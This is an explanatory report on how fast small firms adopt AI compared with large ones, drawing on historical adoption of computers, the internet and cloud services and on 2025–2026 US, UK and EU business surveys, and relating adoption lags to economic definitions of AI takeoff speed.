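# How fast small firms adopt AI, and what that means for takeoff timelines

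## Small firms, adoption and takeoff: the terms and the question

Small firms usually adopt new technologies later than large ones. They were later to adopt computers, the internet and cloud services, and most surveys show the same pattern for artificial intelligence (AI). Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work that make it useful.

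People who study advanced AI disagree about how fast "takeoff" would be. They use the word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, or in which economic growth accelerates sharply because of AI. If millions of small firms are slow to use AI, would that necessarily delay takeoff? The answer depends partly on what "small", "adoption" and "takeoff" mean, and writers use all three words loosely.

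### What counts as a small firm

"Small firm" below means a business with fewer than 50 employees, unless the text gives another limit. US agencies often draw the line at 500, and European ones at 250 for "small and medium" firms. The choice matters because the US has a huge number of tiny firms and a few very large employers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note by a staff member of the Federal Reserve Board, sets out the distribution for firms that have employees:

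| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Even if no firm with fewer than 50 employees ever adopted AI, nearly three-quarters of employees would still work for employers that might.

Small businesses account for much more of the economy when the limit is set at 500 employees. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, counts 36.2 million small businesses, of which 29.8 million have no employees. The 36.2 million make up 99.9% of US firms and account for 45.9% of private-sector employees and 43.5% of gross domestic product (GDP).

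The 44% figure for small businesses' share of US economic activity is from 2014, and the share was already down from 48.0% in 1998, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Businesses Generate 44 Percent of U.S. Economic Activity* (2019). *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) still uses it as the present share. A newer official figure may not come soon. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's page *Small Business* (2026), the US "has no consistent and comprehensive measure of small business activity", and the bureau no longer regularly produces its experimental estimates.

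The think tank ITIF (2024) instead cites McKinsey Global Institute figures, also for firms with fewer than 500 employees, of 39% of value added and 58% of jobs. Much of the gap between the job shares probably comes from how the self-employed are counted. Adding one job for each business without employees would raise the Office of Advocacy's 45.9% to about 56%.

Neither source gives the output of firms with fewer than 50 workers. Multiplying their 26.6% share of employment by the ratio of output to jobs in each source puts their output between 18% and 25% of GDP. This is a rough guess, more likely too high than too low, because it assumes these firms produce as much per worker as the wider group.

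### Adoption, depth and weighting

An adoption rate is the share of firms that report or show any use of a technology in a stated period. Depth of use is how much an adopting firm uses the technology. Researchers measure depth by business functions, tasks, staff, spending or tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes).

A survey that asks about any use of AI can count very different firms as adopters. Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, read thousands of free-text answers from firms with fewer than 500 employees. One firm reported "maybe some auto suggestions when making up marketing materials", while another was using machine learning to optimise groundwater extraction.

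Depth can also grow when adoption does not. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. The researchers were OpenAI staff or paid contractors. Total output in tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted by June 2025. If the starting level is 100, total output rose by about 600 and those firms supplied about 300 of the increase, so about half the growth came from firms that had already adopted.

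The adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its employees. If every US firm with 250 or more employees used AI and no other firm did, the firm-weighted rate would be 0.9% and the employment-weighted rate 56.2%, based on Allen's distribution. If instead every firm with fewer than 50 employees used it and no other firm did, the rates would be 95% and 26.6%.

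Published figures for late 2025 differ almost as widely. Allen cites 18% of firms from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks, and an employment-weighted 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed questions executives. Allen thinks firm size explains a considerable share of the gap, through the weights and the make-up of the samples, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. Switching from equal to employment weights in the Atlanta survey raises the rate only from 69.4% to 78%. That understates the effect of firm size, because firms with under 50 employees are 38% of the sample but 95% of the population. However, Princeton Info's *Census Bureau* (2026) reports a BTOS rate of only 38.5% in June 2026 even among firms with 250 or more employees, the top size class. Reweighting the size classes therefore can't bring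 the BTOS figure close to 78%, though giant firms within the top class could raise it somewhat. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondent must explain much of the rest.

### The adoption curve and how to read a lag

Adoption tends to follow an S-shape: slow at first, fastest around the middle, then slow again as it nears a ceiling. The economist Zvi Griliches made the pattern measurable with data on hybrid seed corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to each US state and crop district, which reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption started, how fast it went and where it stopped. One way to write the curve is

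P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where P(t) is the adoption rate in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed and m is the midpoint, the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. With b = 1, adoption takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling. With b = 0.5 it takes eight.

Take large firms with a ceiling of 80%, a speed of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10. Give small firms the same curve, shifted three years later:

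| Year | Large firms | Small firms | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9.5% | 2.3% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 40.0% | 14.6% | 25.4 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 28.3 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 65.4% | 10.8 |

The adoption lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is the number of years small firms take to reach a given adoption rate after large firms do. In this example, the lag is three years at every rate, but the vertical gap nearly quadruples and then shrinks. A widening gap in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that small firms are falling further behind in time.

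Real curves need not be parallel. If the small firms had a speed of 0.4 and a midpoint in year 13, their lag would be two years at the 10% level and four years at the 70% level. If their ceiling were 50%, they would never reach 70%, and the lag at that level would be undefined.

Ceilings are also very hard to estimate early. Far below its midpoint, a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits early data about as well as a high ceiling with a late one. For example, the large firms' curve above gives 3.8% in year 4, while a curve with half the ceiling and a midpoint about 17 months earlier gives 3.6%.

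Measuring a lag doesn't establish its cause, either. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated when each area first planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrid seed. Parts of Iowa got there in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Most of the twelve-year gap was therefore a wait for a usable product rather than caution among southern farmers. That wait doesn't count as adoption friction, which means any cost or obstacle, other than the tool's own shortcomings, that delays profitable use. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid corn levelled off at only 30% to 60% of acreage because it wasn't profitable on the poorer land.

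Depth lagged adoption even among the keenest farmers. Almost nobody in Iowa planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed on the first try.

### Two meanings of takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories don't define when a takeoff starts or ends. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test checkable against economic statistics. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

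Even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year a doubling takes more than two decades. Past growth has mostly fit the slow pattern, in which the world economy doubles in some number of years only after first doubling in four times as many. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) finds only two possible exceptions, the millennium after 4000 BC and, on much sparser records, the period around the start of farming.

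Whether takeoff counts as slow depends on how fast AI output grows while it is still small. In the discussion under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a reply that appears to be Christiano's gives the simplest case, where AI output just adds to human output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, so with a little human growth the total had already doubled, and takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output instead grew fivefold a year, the one-year doubling would start when AI output was a third of human output. Takeoff would then be fast, because AI would have added only about a third to the total over the previous four years.

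The same reply raises its estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. It also gives reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the simple model predicts, mainly that people and AI systems produce more together than they would separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, objected to the test in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that a four-year doubling requires intermediate AI systems to overcome every barrier to mass adoption and then double the world economy before much better systems arrive. He gave the example of vaccines, which can take a day to design, with the rest of the time going to bureaucracy.

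If this is right, slow adoption can make a fast takeoff more likely. Firms that leave early systems unused make the four-year doubling less likely, and if very powerful AI arrives and output explodes before that doubling has happened, the takeoff counts as fast.

A rival approach leaves adoption out of the definition. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson mainly tracks the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Because this measures what AI could do, a system able to do a bookkeeper's job counts in full even if no firm uses it.

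In this report, economic takeoff means takeoff measured by output, as in Christiano's test. Research takeoff means takeoff measured by AI capability and driven by AI systems doing AI research. Research takeoff could be well under way before economic takeoff shows up in any statistics.

### From a new model to its effects

Several things have to happen before a better AI model makes the economy richer. A developer releases the model, and someone builds it into a product that suits a particular kind of business. A firm starts using the product, and then reorganises its work around it. Output doesn't rise much until the firm has reorganised.

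Small firms can get stuck at different points. One health practice told the San Francisco Fed's researchers that most tools meeting US medical privacy law came at enterprise prices, so the available products held that practice back. Adoption can also take no effort. Another respondent complained that bookkeeping software had added AI features that the user couldn't turn off. A feature that arrives in an update raises the adoption rate immediately but may not change how the firm works.

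Reorganising the work is usually the slow part. Chatterji and colleagues draw on decades of research on earlier general-purpose technologies, in which firms needed experiments, further investment and organisational change before they benefited from a new tool. Results can even get worse before they improve, a pattern economists call a J-curve. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports this pattern even among large US companies with specialist staff and money to spare. Profits followed a J-curve at those that had built AI deeply into their processes, and AI has had little effect on their productivity so far.

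Not every effect of AI needs the whole chain, and this is why the question about small firms splits into three.

Slow adoption can delay economic growth because AI adds nothing to output until firms use it. Growth from AI therefore requires firms across a large part of the economy to complete every step of adoption. Small firms' share of output limits how much they can hold back growth directly, but larger firms also depend on them as suppliers and customers.

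Slow adoption by small firms could delay AI research mainly by reducing the revenue that helps fund the next round of computers and experiments. The adopters that matter most for research are the AI developers themselves, who are few and eager to use AI.

Does slow adoption by small firms delay AI's effects on security and national power? An attacker can use a better hacking tool the day it arrives, without waiting for small firms to adopt AI. Defence may be delayed, though, if it depends on those firms updating their software.

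## How small firms took up computers, the internet and cloud services

Small firms took up computers, the internet and cloud services later than large firms, with lags ranging from a few years to well over a decade. The lag depends on how demanding the use was and on the level of adoption at which it is measured. Official figures by firm size are patchy, but Australia's statisticians tracked very small firms for long enough to allow some estimates of the lag in years. US and EU figures supplement the Australian data.

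### Computers

Affordable desktop computers came on the market in the early 1980s. Almost two decades later, many of the smallest US businesses still had none. Mach and Wolken, in *Financial Services Used by Small Businesses*, report computer use from two Federal Reserve surveys of firms with fewer than 500 employees, counting owners who work in the firm as employees:

| Employees | Used computers, 1998 | Used computers, 2003 |
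| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | 63.2% | 80.3% |
| 2–4 | 72.3% | 82.1% |
| 5–19 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 20–49 | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| 50–99 | 94.2% | 98.3% |
| 100–499 | 96.5% | 100.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows fell from 33 percentage points to 20. But in 2003, firms with two to four people still hadn't reached the rate that firms with 5 to 19 people had in 1998, which put them more than five years behind slightly larger firms.

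Some of the rise probably came from new firms replacing old ones, rather than from owners changing their minds. In 2003, 88% of firms with less than five years under their current owners used computers, compared with 79% of those with 25 years or more.

Australia's smallest firms started from a lower level of computer use, which rose quickly until 2001 and then more slowly. In June 1998, 55% of firms with one to four staff used personal computers, against 99.8% of firms with 100 or more, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business Use of Information Technology, Preliminary, 1997-98* (1999). By June 2001, the share among the smallest firms was 79%, according to the Bureau's *Year Book Australia, 2003* (2003). The Bureau's *Business Use of IT* puts it at 85.4% in 2005–06, a gain of only six points in about five years.

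These rates count a firm with one computer in the back office the same as a firm with one on every desk. Spending gives a better idea of how heavily firms used computers. *Main Street in the Digital Age* (Buckley and Montes 2002), a US Commerce Department study, used unpublished Census Bureau data for 1998. Firms with fewer than 25 employees spent $367 per employee on computers and related equipment, while firms with 500 or more spent $1,147. The difference isn't just due to industry mix, since within retail alone the figures were $180 and $537, also a ratio of about three to one.

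Small firms bought less equipment of every kind, but they weren't especially reluctant to buy computers, which took up 17% of their equipment spending, compared with 13% at the largest firms.

### The internet: access and deeper use

The internet spread faster than computers had. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, who studied its use by US businesses, knew of no earlier major technology that had reached such a wide range of industries so soon after its introduction.

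Australian data cover almost the whole course of adoption among the smallest firms. The table adds figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Summary of IT Use and Innovation in Australian Business, 2011-12* and its *Business Use of Information Technology*, which covers 2013–14. Years end in June. "Smallest" means fewer than five staff, and "large" means 100 or more up to 2001 and 200 or more after that.

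| Year | Internet, smallest firms | Internet, large firms | Web presence, smallest firms | Web presence, large firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 26% | 90% | – | – |
| 2001 | 64% | 99% | 14% | 81% |
| 2006 | 77.6% | 99.9% | 21.5% | 94.1% |
| 2012 | 90.2% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| 2014 | 93.3% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 97.2% |

Large firms had reached 90% by June 1998. The smallest firms were at 89.1% in 2010–11, according to the bureau's *Summary of IT Use and Innovation in Australian Business, 2010-11*, and passed 90% the year after. They therefore reached that level at least 13 years after large firms.

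The lag was much shorter at lower levels of adoption. The smallest firms had reached 64% by June 2001. Large firms must have passed 64% before June 1998, but few businesses of any size were online before about 1995, so the lag at that level was probably between three and six years. The smallest firms then took more than a decade to get from 64% to 90%.

The gap in internet access between large firms and the smallest firms shrank from 64 percentage points to under 7, but the gap in web presence fell only from 67 points in 2001 to 60 in 2014. In 2014, 37% of the smallest firms had a website. Large firms had passed that level before June 2001, so the smallest firms were at least 13 years behind.

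US firms show a similar split between easy and demanding uses. Between 1998 and 2003, the share of firms online rose from 54% to 74% among those with two to four people, and from 88% to 99% among those with 100 to 499. These shares are Mach and Wolken's rates for computer use multiplied by their rates for internet access among computer users. Over the same period, online banking rose from 9% to 35% of the smaller firms and from 36% to 78% of the larger ones, so the smaller firms were a little over five years behind in adopting it. Small firms had to do little to use online banking, because the bank had built the system.

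Most of the more ambitious uses required firms to build their own systems. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) distinguished two kinds of internet use, with data on 86,879 US business sites at the end of 2000. "Participation" meant basic use such as email and browsing. "Enhancement" meant using the internet to change how the business ran, and a site qualified only if it had committed to at least two projects from a list that included internet-based purchasing, customer service and technical support. The paper estimated participation at 88.6% and enhancement at 12.6%.

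Every site in the sample had at least 100 employees, although people sometimes cite the 88.6% as if it covered all businesses. Forman and colleagues warn that the figure may overstate participation among businesses generally, and that very small sites rarely made the deeper investments. The 12.6% therefore describes fairly large workplaces, and the rate at small ones would have been even lower.

In June 2001, 22% of Australian businesses of all sizes had a website, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Only 3% of those with a website had connected it to their accounting, stock control or other internal systems, which is fewer than 1% of all businesses.

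Deep use was slow because a general technology doesn't fit any particular business when it arrives. Each firm has to work out new procedures, and often new software, around the tool, which economists call "co-invention". In *City or Country* (2004), Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein argue that firms often need outside specialists for this work, and that specialists are easier to find in cities. After controlling for industry, they found that rural sites were slightly more likely than urban ones to have basic access, but urban sites were about one percentage point more likely to have made the deeper investments. That difference is modest, even against an average of 12.6%, and other features of cities could explain it.

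Small firms have a similar problem wherever they are, because they have too few computer users to keep an in-house IT specialist busy. In Australia in 1998, each such specialist supported 27 users on average. A firm of five has to hire help by the hour or leave the job to the owner.

Online selling shows how long small firms can take to adopt a technology. In 2013–14, 27.5% of Australia's smallest firms received orders over the internet. Firms with 200 or more staff had reached 28.0% by 2005–06, so the smallest firms were about eight years or more behind. Over the same period, the gap between the two groups widened from 9 percentage points to 21. The smallest firms made up 61% of businesses in 2013–14 but received only about 8% of the income from internet orders.

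### Cloud services

Cloud computing means renting software, storage or computing power over the internet. Firms that used it no longer had to buy a server and employ someone to look after it, which should have suited small firms well.

Three sets of Australian Bureau of Statistics figures show the use of paid cloud services by firm size. iTnews reported the first two, in *ABS issues first survey of Australian cloud use* and then *Cloud computing adoption in Australia is booming*, and Arboleda (2021) reported the latest in *More Aussie businesses using cloud technology*.

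| Year | 0–4 staff | 200 or more staff | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–14 | 16% | 37% | 21 |
| 2015–16 | 25% | 60% | 35 |
| 2019–20 | 49% | 81% | 32 |

If adoption rose steadily between surveys, the smallest firms were four to five years behind large ones. They reached 37% adoption in about 2017–18, four years after large firms. Large firms reached 49% in about 2014–15, and the smallest did so five years later.

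The cloud lag is much shorter than the internet's 13 years, but it is measured at adoption levels between 37% and 49%, while the 13-year lag is measured at 90%. At 64%, the internet lag was probably three to six years, about the same as for the cloud. These figures don't show that small firms were any quicker to adopt the cloud than the internet.

In the EU, 17.8% of firms paid for cloud services in 2014 and 52.7% in 2025, according to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share at 52% for small and medium firms and 85% for large ones. Eurostat's business survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees and groups small firms with medium ones, so the gap between small and large firms can be wider than these figures show. In Lithuania, for example, 32.7% of firms with 10 to 49 employees bought cloud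 services in 2023, compared with 78.9% of firms with 250 or more, according to Statistics Lithuania's *Digital Economy and Society in Lithuania* (2023).

Most cloud use is also fairly shallow. Among EU firms that pay for cloud services, 85% use them for email and 72% for office software. Only 28% rent computing power to run their own software, and 26% rent a platform for developing software. About 45% of all EU firms pay for cloud email, and about 15% rent computing power.

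The table compares several technologies using the EU's 2025 figures. One of them is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs functions such as accounts, stock and orders in one system. The ERP figures come from Politis' *Cyprus Close to EU Average in E-Business App Use*. The table's first column covers small and medium firms together, except in the ERP row, where it covers small firms only.

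| Technology | Smaller firms | Large firms | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband | 94% | 99% | 5 |
| Online sales | 23% | 48% | 25 |
| Paid cloud services | 52% | 85% | 33 |
| ERP software | 41% | 89% | 48 |

Small firms have nearly caught up with large ones in broadband use. The gap is widest for ERP software, which a firm can hardly install without changing how it works, although part of the difference comes from the narrower size class.

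The US Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, sent to about 850,000 firms, covered both cloud services and AI. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (2020), by Zolas and colleagues, found that digital records were widespread, some use of the cloud was common, and AI was rare. Firms tend to adopt these technologies in layers, and most firms that had AI also had the more common ones.

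*AI adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, used the same survey to measure AI use in 2017, well before chatbots, counting five technologies that included machine learning and voice recognition. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, though most firms with over 5,000 employees did. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18%. Only 2.2% of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production. Younger firms were more likely to use AI than older ones of the same size and industry, which fits the pattern of computer use by years of ownership.

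### Two explanations of delay

Economists usually explain that firms adopt a technology slowly either because it isn't yet profitable enough or because it becomes profitable only after they reorganize the business around it.

Griliches's classic work on hybrid corn found that farmers switched faster in places where switching was more profitable. His measures of profitability included the gain in yield per acre and the average number of acres of corn per farm. Acreage matters because learning about a new seed takes about the same effort on any farm, but a large farm gains more from switching.

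The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose a tool saves any firm $500 a year per worker, and choosing it, setting it up and learning it costs the firm $5,000 in staff time. A firm with 100 workers recovers the cost in about five weeks. A firm with five workers needs two years, and may reasonably wait for a cheaper version.

One study suggests that the benefit of computers per user doesn't depend much on firm size. It covered 18,009 American workers in 1991 and, according to a summary by the U.S. Small Business Administration, found that the extra pay associated with using a computer was nearly constant across firm sizes. This is weak evidence about productivity, because employers may have given computers to people who would have earned more anyway.

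Owners often say that a technology doesn't suit their business, and this was the most common reason Australian businesses gave in 2001 for not having one. Among businesses without the technology, 37% gave this reason for computers, 44% for the internet and 48% for websites. If they were right, adoption was low because the technology suited only some businesses, rather than because obstacles slowed its spread. But many were wrong about the internet, or right only for a while. In 2001, about 14% of all Australian businesses had no internet access and thought it unsuitable. By 2014, only 5% had no access for any reason, though the internet had become more useful by then and some of the businesses that had thought it unsuitable had presumably closed. The owners' view has held up better for websites, since the share of businesses with one barely moved between 2012–13 and 2013–14, at about 47%.

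The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of reorganisation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Steam-powered factories ran their machines from long rotating shafts, so managers had to place the machines where the shafts could reach them. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because factories could then spread out on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. This usually meant a new building, and owners were reluctant to scrap old ones that still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. They supplied slightly more than half by the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened, and manufacturing productivity surged only then.

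Griliches's account can explain why a five-person firm buys later than a large one. David's better explains why so many firms had the internet in 2000 but so few had changed their operations. The two accounts overlap because the cost of reorganising reduces the profit from adopting.

Comparisons between countries show a similar split over a much longer period. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) found that the gap between when rich and poor countries first adopted technologies had narrowed, while the gap in how widely they eventually used them had grown.

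Within two decades, Australia's smallest firms nearly caught up with larger ones in internet access but fell further behind in the share that took orders online. The pattern across countries is similar, although the 45-year lag there is measured from a technology's invention, not between large and small businesses.

### What the series can't be made to show

Comparing these technologies can't show whether small firms are adopting faster, because the definitions of use differ and a stricter definition makes adoption look slower. A firm "used computers" if it had one. It used the cloud only if it paid for it, so a shop with free webmail counted as an internet user but not a cloud user. In the 2018 survey, a firm used AI only if one of the listed technologies played a part in production.

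Estimates of adoption can differ even for a single technology. Williams (2000), in *Small Business Expansions in Electronic Commerce*, reports that 85% of US firms with fewer than 100 employees had personal computers in 1999. Buckley and Montes cite a private survey that found just over 80% among firms with 25 or fewer employees in May 2001. Computer ownership among small firms surely didn't fall in between, but the two figures cover firms of different sizes. Williams warns that researchers set the upper limit for a "small" business anywhere from 3 to 499 employees.

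Comparisons between size classes in the same survey are much safer, because firms in both classes answered the same question. The lags above mostly rest on such comparisons, although some span changes in the survey. Even these comparisons describe classes of firms rather than individual firms. A shop that grows from four staff to six moves to another size class, and a firm that closes drops out.

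### How well the history fits AI

AI is easier for small firms to start using than earlier technologies were. A small firm in the 1990s had to buy a computer and get an internet connection. Today nearly all firms in rich countries have both and can start using AI for free or for a monthly fee. Generative AI may also be unusually useful to small firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* points to tasks such as marketing, website design and product descriptions that a small firm would otherwise need a specialist or outside contractor to do. In 2023–24, US firms with one to four employees used AI more than mid-sized firms did.

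Small firms' use of the cloud is a reason for caution about how fast they will adopt AI, because the cloud had most of the same advantages. It came over existing connections, needed no capital purchase and replaced specialists that small firms couldn't afford. Even so, Australia's smallest firms were four to five years behind larger ones, and nearly half of the EU's small and medium firms still don't pay for cloud services. In 2025, the gap in AI use between the EU's large and smaller firms was 36 percentage points, close to the gap for the cloud.

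Many tiny firms arguably had little need for the cloud. A business that never had a server gains less from renting one, whereas almost every business writes emails, answers customers and does its accounts, all of which AI can help with. This is a good reason to expect basic use of AI to spread faster than the cloud did, but a weaker reason to expect the same of deep use, where David's point still applies. McElheran and colleagues found that firms using AI relied more on digital records and cloud services than other firms. An AI system can't do much with a stock list it can't read, and many small firms keep their records on paper or in separate programs.

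Reorganising could be easier in a small firm because there are no departments to negotiate with and the owner can change procedures quickly. The owner usually has the least time to do it, though. The historical data don't separate these two effects, but small firms' slow progress in online selling suggests that flexibility wasn't enough.

The strongest reason to doubt the precedent is that AI can do some of the co-invention itself. Owners couldn't use electric motors to redesign their factories, or get advice from 1990s computers on how to use them. AI systems can already write the software that connects a website to a stock system, a connection few Australian businesses had in 2001. If AI can eventually do this reliably for owners with no technical knowledge, small firms could adopt its deeper uses much sooner than they did those of the internet. Otherwise, a reasonable first guess is a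 lag of around five years for basic use and well over a decade for the slowest firms and the deeper uses.

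## What business surveys say about AI use by firm size

In official surveys, about a quarter of small firms in the US and Britain used AI in 2026, compared with 40% to 50% of large ones. Surveys of executives and polls by trade bodies and software companies give much higher rates, some above 75%. The results differ mostly on light use. Surveys that ask whether AI has become central to the business get low figures almost everywhere.

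### The official US count

The BTOS is the best source for the share of US firms using AI. The Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks for a year. About 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025, according to Allen. The sample leaves out farms and businesses without employees.

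The BTOS has a low response rate. It carried a long set of extra AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the answers for the Census Bureau, reports that about 117,000 businesses responded in that period, or around 10% of those contacted. If AI users were more likely to respond, the published rates of AI use would be too high. But the regular questions are mostly about subjects such as revenue, staffing and prices, so interest in AI probably has little effect on who responds.

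The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* covers survey rounds from mid-December 2025 to 3 May 2026. Overall use stayed between 17% and 20%, and was 19.8% in the last round. About 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 and under 20% of firms with four or fewer. Over the period, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but showed no statistically significant change among smaller firms.

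That account is already out of date. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives BTOS rates of AI use for all US businesses of 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the round that ended on 4 October 2026. The rate rose by 2.5 percentage points in the six months to early May and by almost 5 points in the next five months.

Most of the later rise must have come from small firms, simply because nearly all firms are small. The developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted averages of the latest six rounds, up to the release of 22 October:

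| Employees | Used AI in the past two weeks |
| --- | --- |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Firms with 50 or more employees are only 5% of all firms, so at these rates they contribute about 1.6 points to the national 24.6%. The other 23 points come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, which puts their rate at about 24%. The same calculation for November 2025 gives about 17%. This estimate combines a single round with six-round averages, so it could be off by a point or so, but it's hard to see how small firms' adoption rate could have stayed flat.

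The smallest firms don't always have the lowest rate of AI use. Bonney and colleagues describe a J-shaped pattern, in which use dips slightly as firm size increases, then climbs towards the largest firms. Allen also finds more AI use among the smallest firms than their size alone would predict, possibly because many of them are young. The dip may be disappearing. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, with data up to 9 August 2026, shows use rising steadily across seven size classes, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest.

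### Why the US series has a break

Until the autumn of 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The Census Bureau chose this wording to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025 it changed the question to cover AI use in any business function, including marketing, bookkeeping and hiring.

The measured adoption rate jumped when the survey question changed. Under the old wording, it rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Allen's growth figures imply about 9.6% in September 2025. Two months later, the first figure under the new wording was 17.3%. Adoption had been growing by about a third of a point a month, so real growth would explain less than one point of the roughly eight-point jump, and the new wording explains the rest.

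AI use among US firms grew about 2.6-fold in two years on the old question and 1.4-fold in 11 months on the new one. Multiplying the two gives a bit under fourfold, but this assumes that production uses and other uses grow at the same pace, which nobody has shown. Joining the two series without adjusting for the change of question would make growth look nearly sevenfold in three years, from 3.7% to 24.6%.

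Scaling up the old figures doesn't work either, because the jump differed between industries. The think tank EIG compared the two measures by sector, using the September and November rounds. Allen puts the jump at 10.6 percentage points in professional services (a 47% increase) and 7.5 points in manufacturing (a 159% increase). Those figures imply that the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing. Multiplying the old rates by the national ratio of 1.8 would give 41% for professional services and only 8% or 9% for manufacturing.

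The change also altered the pattern by firm size, which is a particular problem for research on small firms. On the old question, Allen found similar rates in all three size classes below 250 employees, and Willison's chart shows every class between 7% and 13% in September 2025. On the new question, rates rose much more steeply with firm size. The wording alone would cause some of this, because a firm with a dozen departments has many more chances to say yes to "any business function" than a firm with three people. In a joined series, small firms would seem to fall suddenly behind in November 2025, even though nothing in particular had happened to them.

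The old series also led to at least one false alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo used BTOS data for a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Responses to the current question show that use among large firms has risen steadily throughout 2026.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain's Office for National Statistics has a longer unbroken series, reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). Among firms with 10 or more employees, the share using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. In the latest round, 28% of firms with 0 to 9 employees used AI, compared with 49% of firms with 250 or more.

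The headline series leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees because their answers are weighted so heavily that a few can change the total substantially. Most British firms are that small, so the rate for all firms would be not much above 28%. The survey also excludes finance, which is one of the heaviest users of AI in other data. As in the US, the survey is voluntary, and 26.7% of firms responded in the June round.

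The smallest firms seem to be roughly two years behind large ones in adopting AI. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026), using the same survey, reports that AI use among firms with 250 or more staff rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. If the rise was steady, these firms passed 28% around the middle of 2024. The smallest firms were at 28% in June 2026.

The Bennett School describes British adoption as a "two-speed race" in which large firms are pulling further ahead. The gap in percentage points is growing, but it would also grow if small firms stayed a constant two years behind. A two-year lag is shorter than the four-to-five-year lag for cloud services in Australia, though the Australian lag was measured at higher rates of adoption. In the US, AI use among large firms was almost certainly above 24% when the current survey question began in November 2025. This makes the American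 lag at least 11 months, but the data can't yet show how much longer it is.

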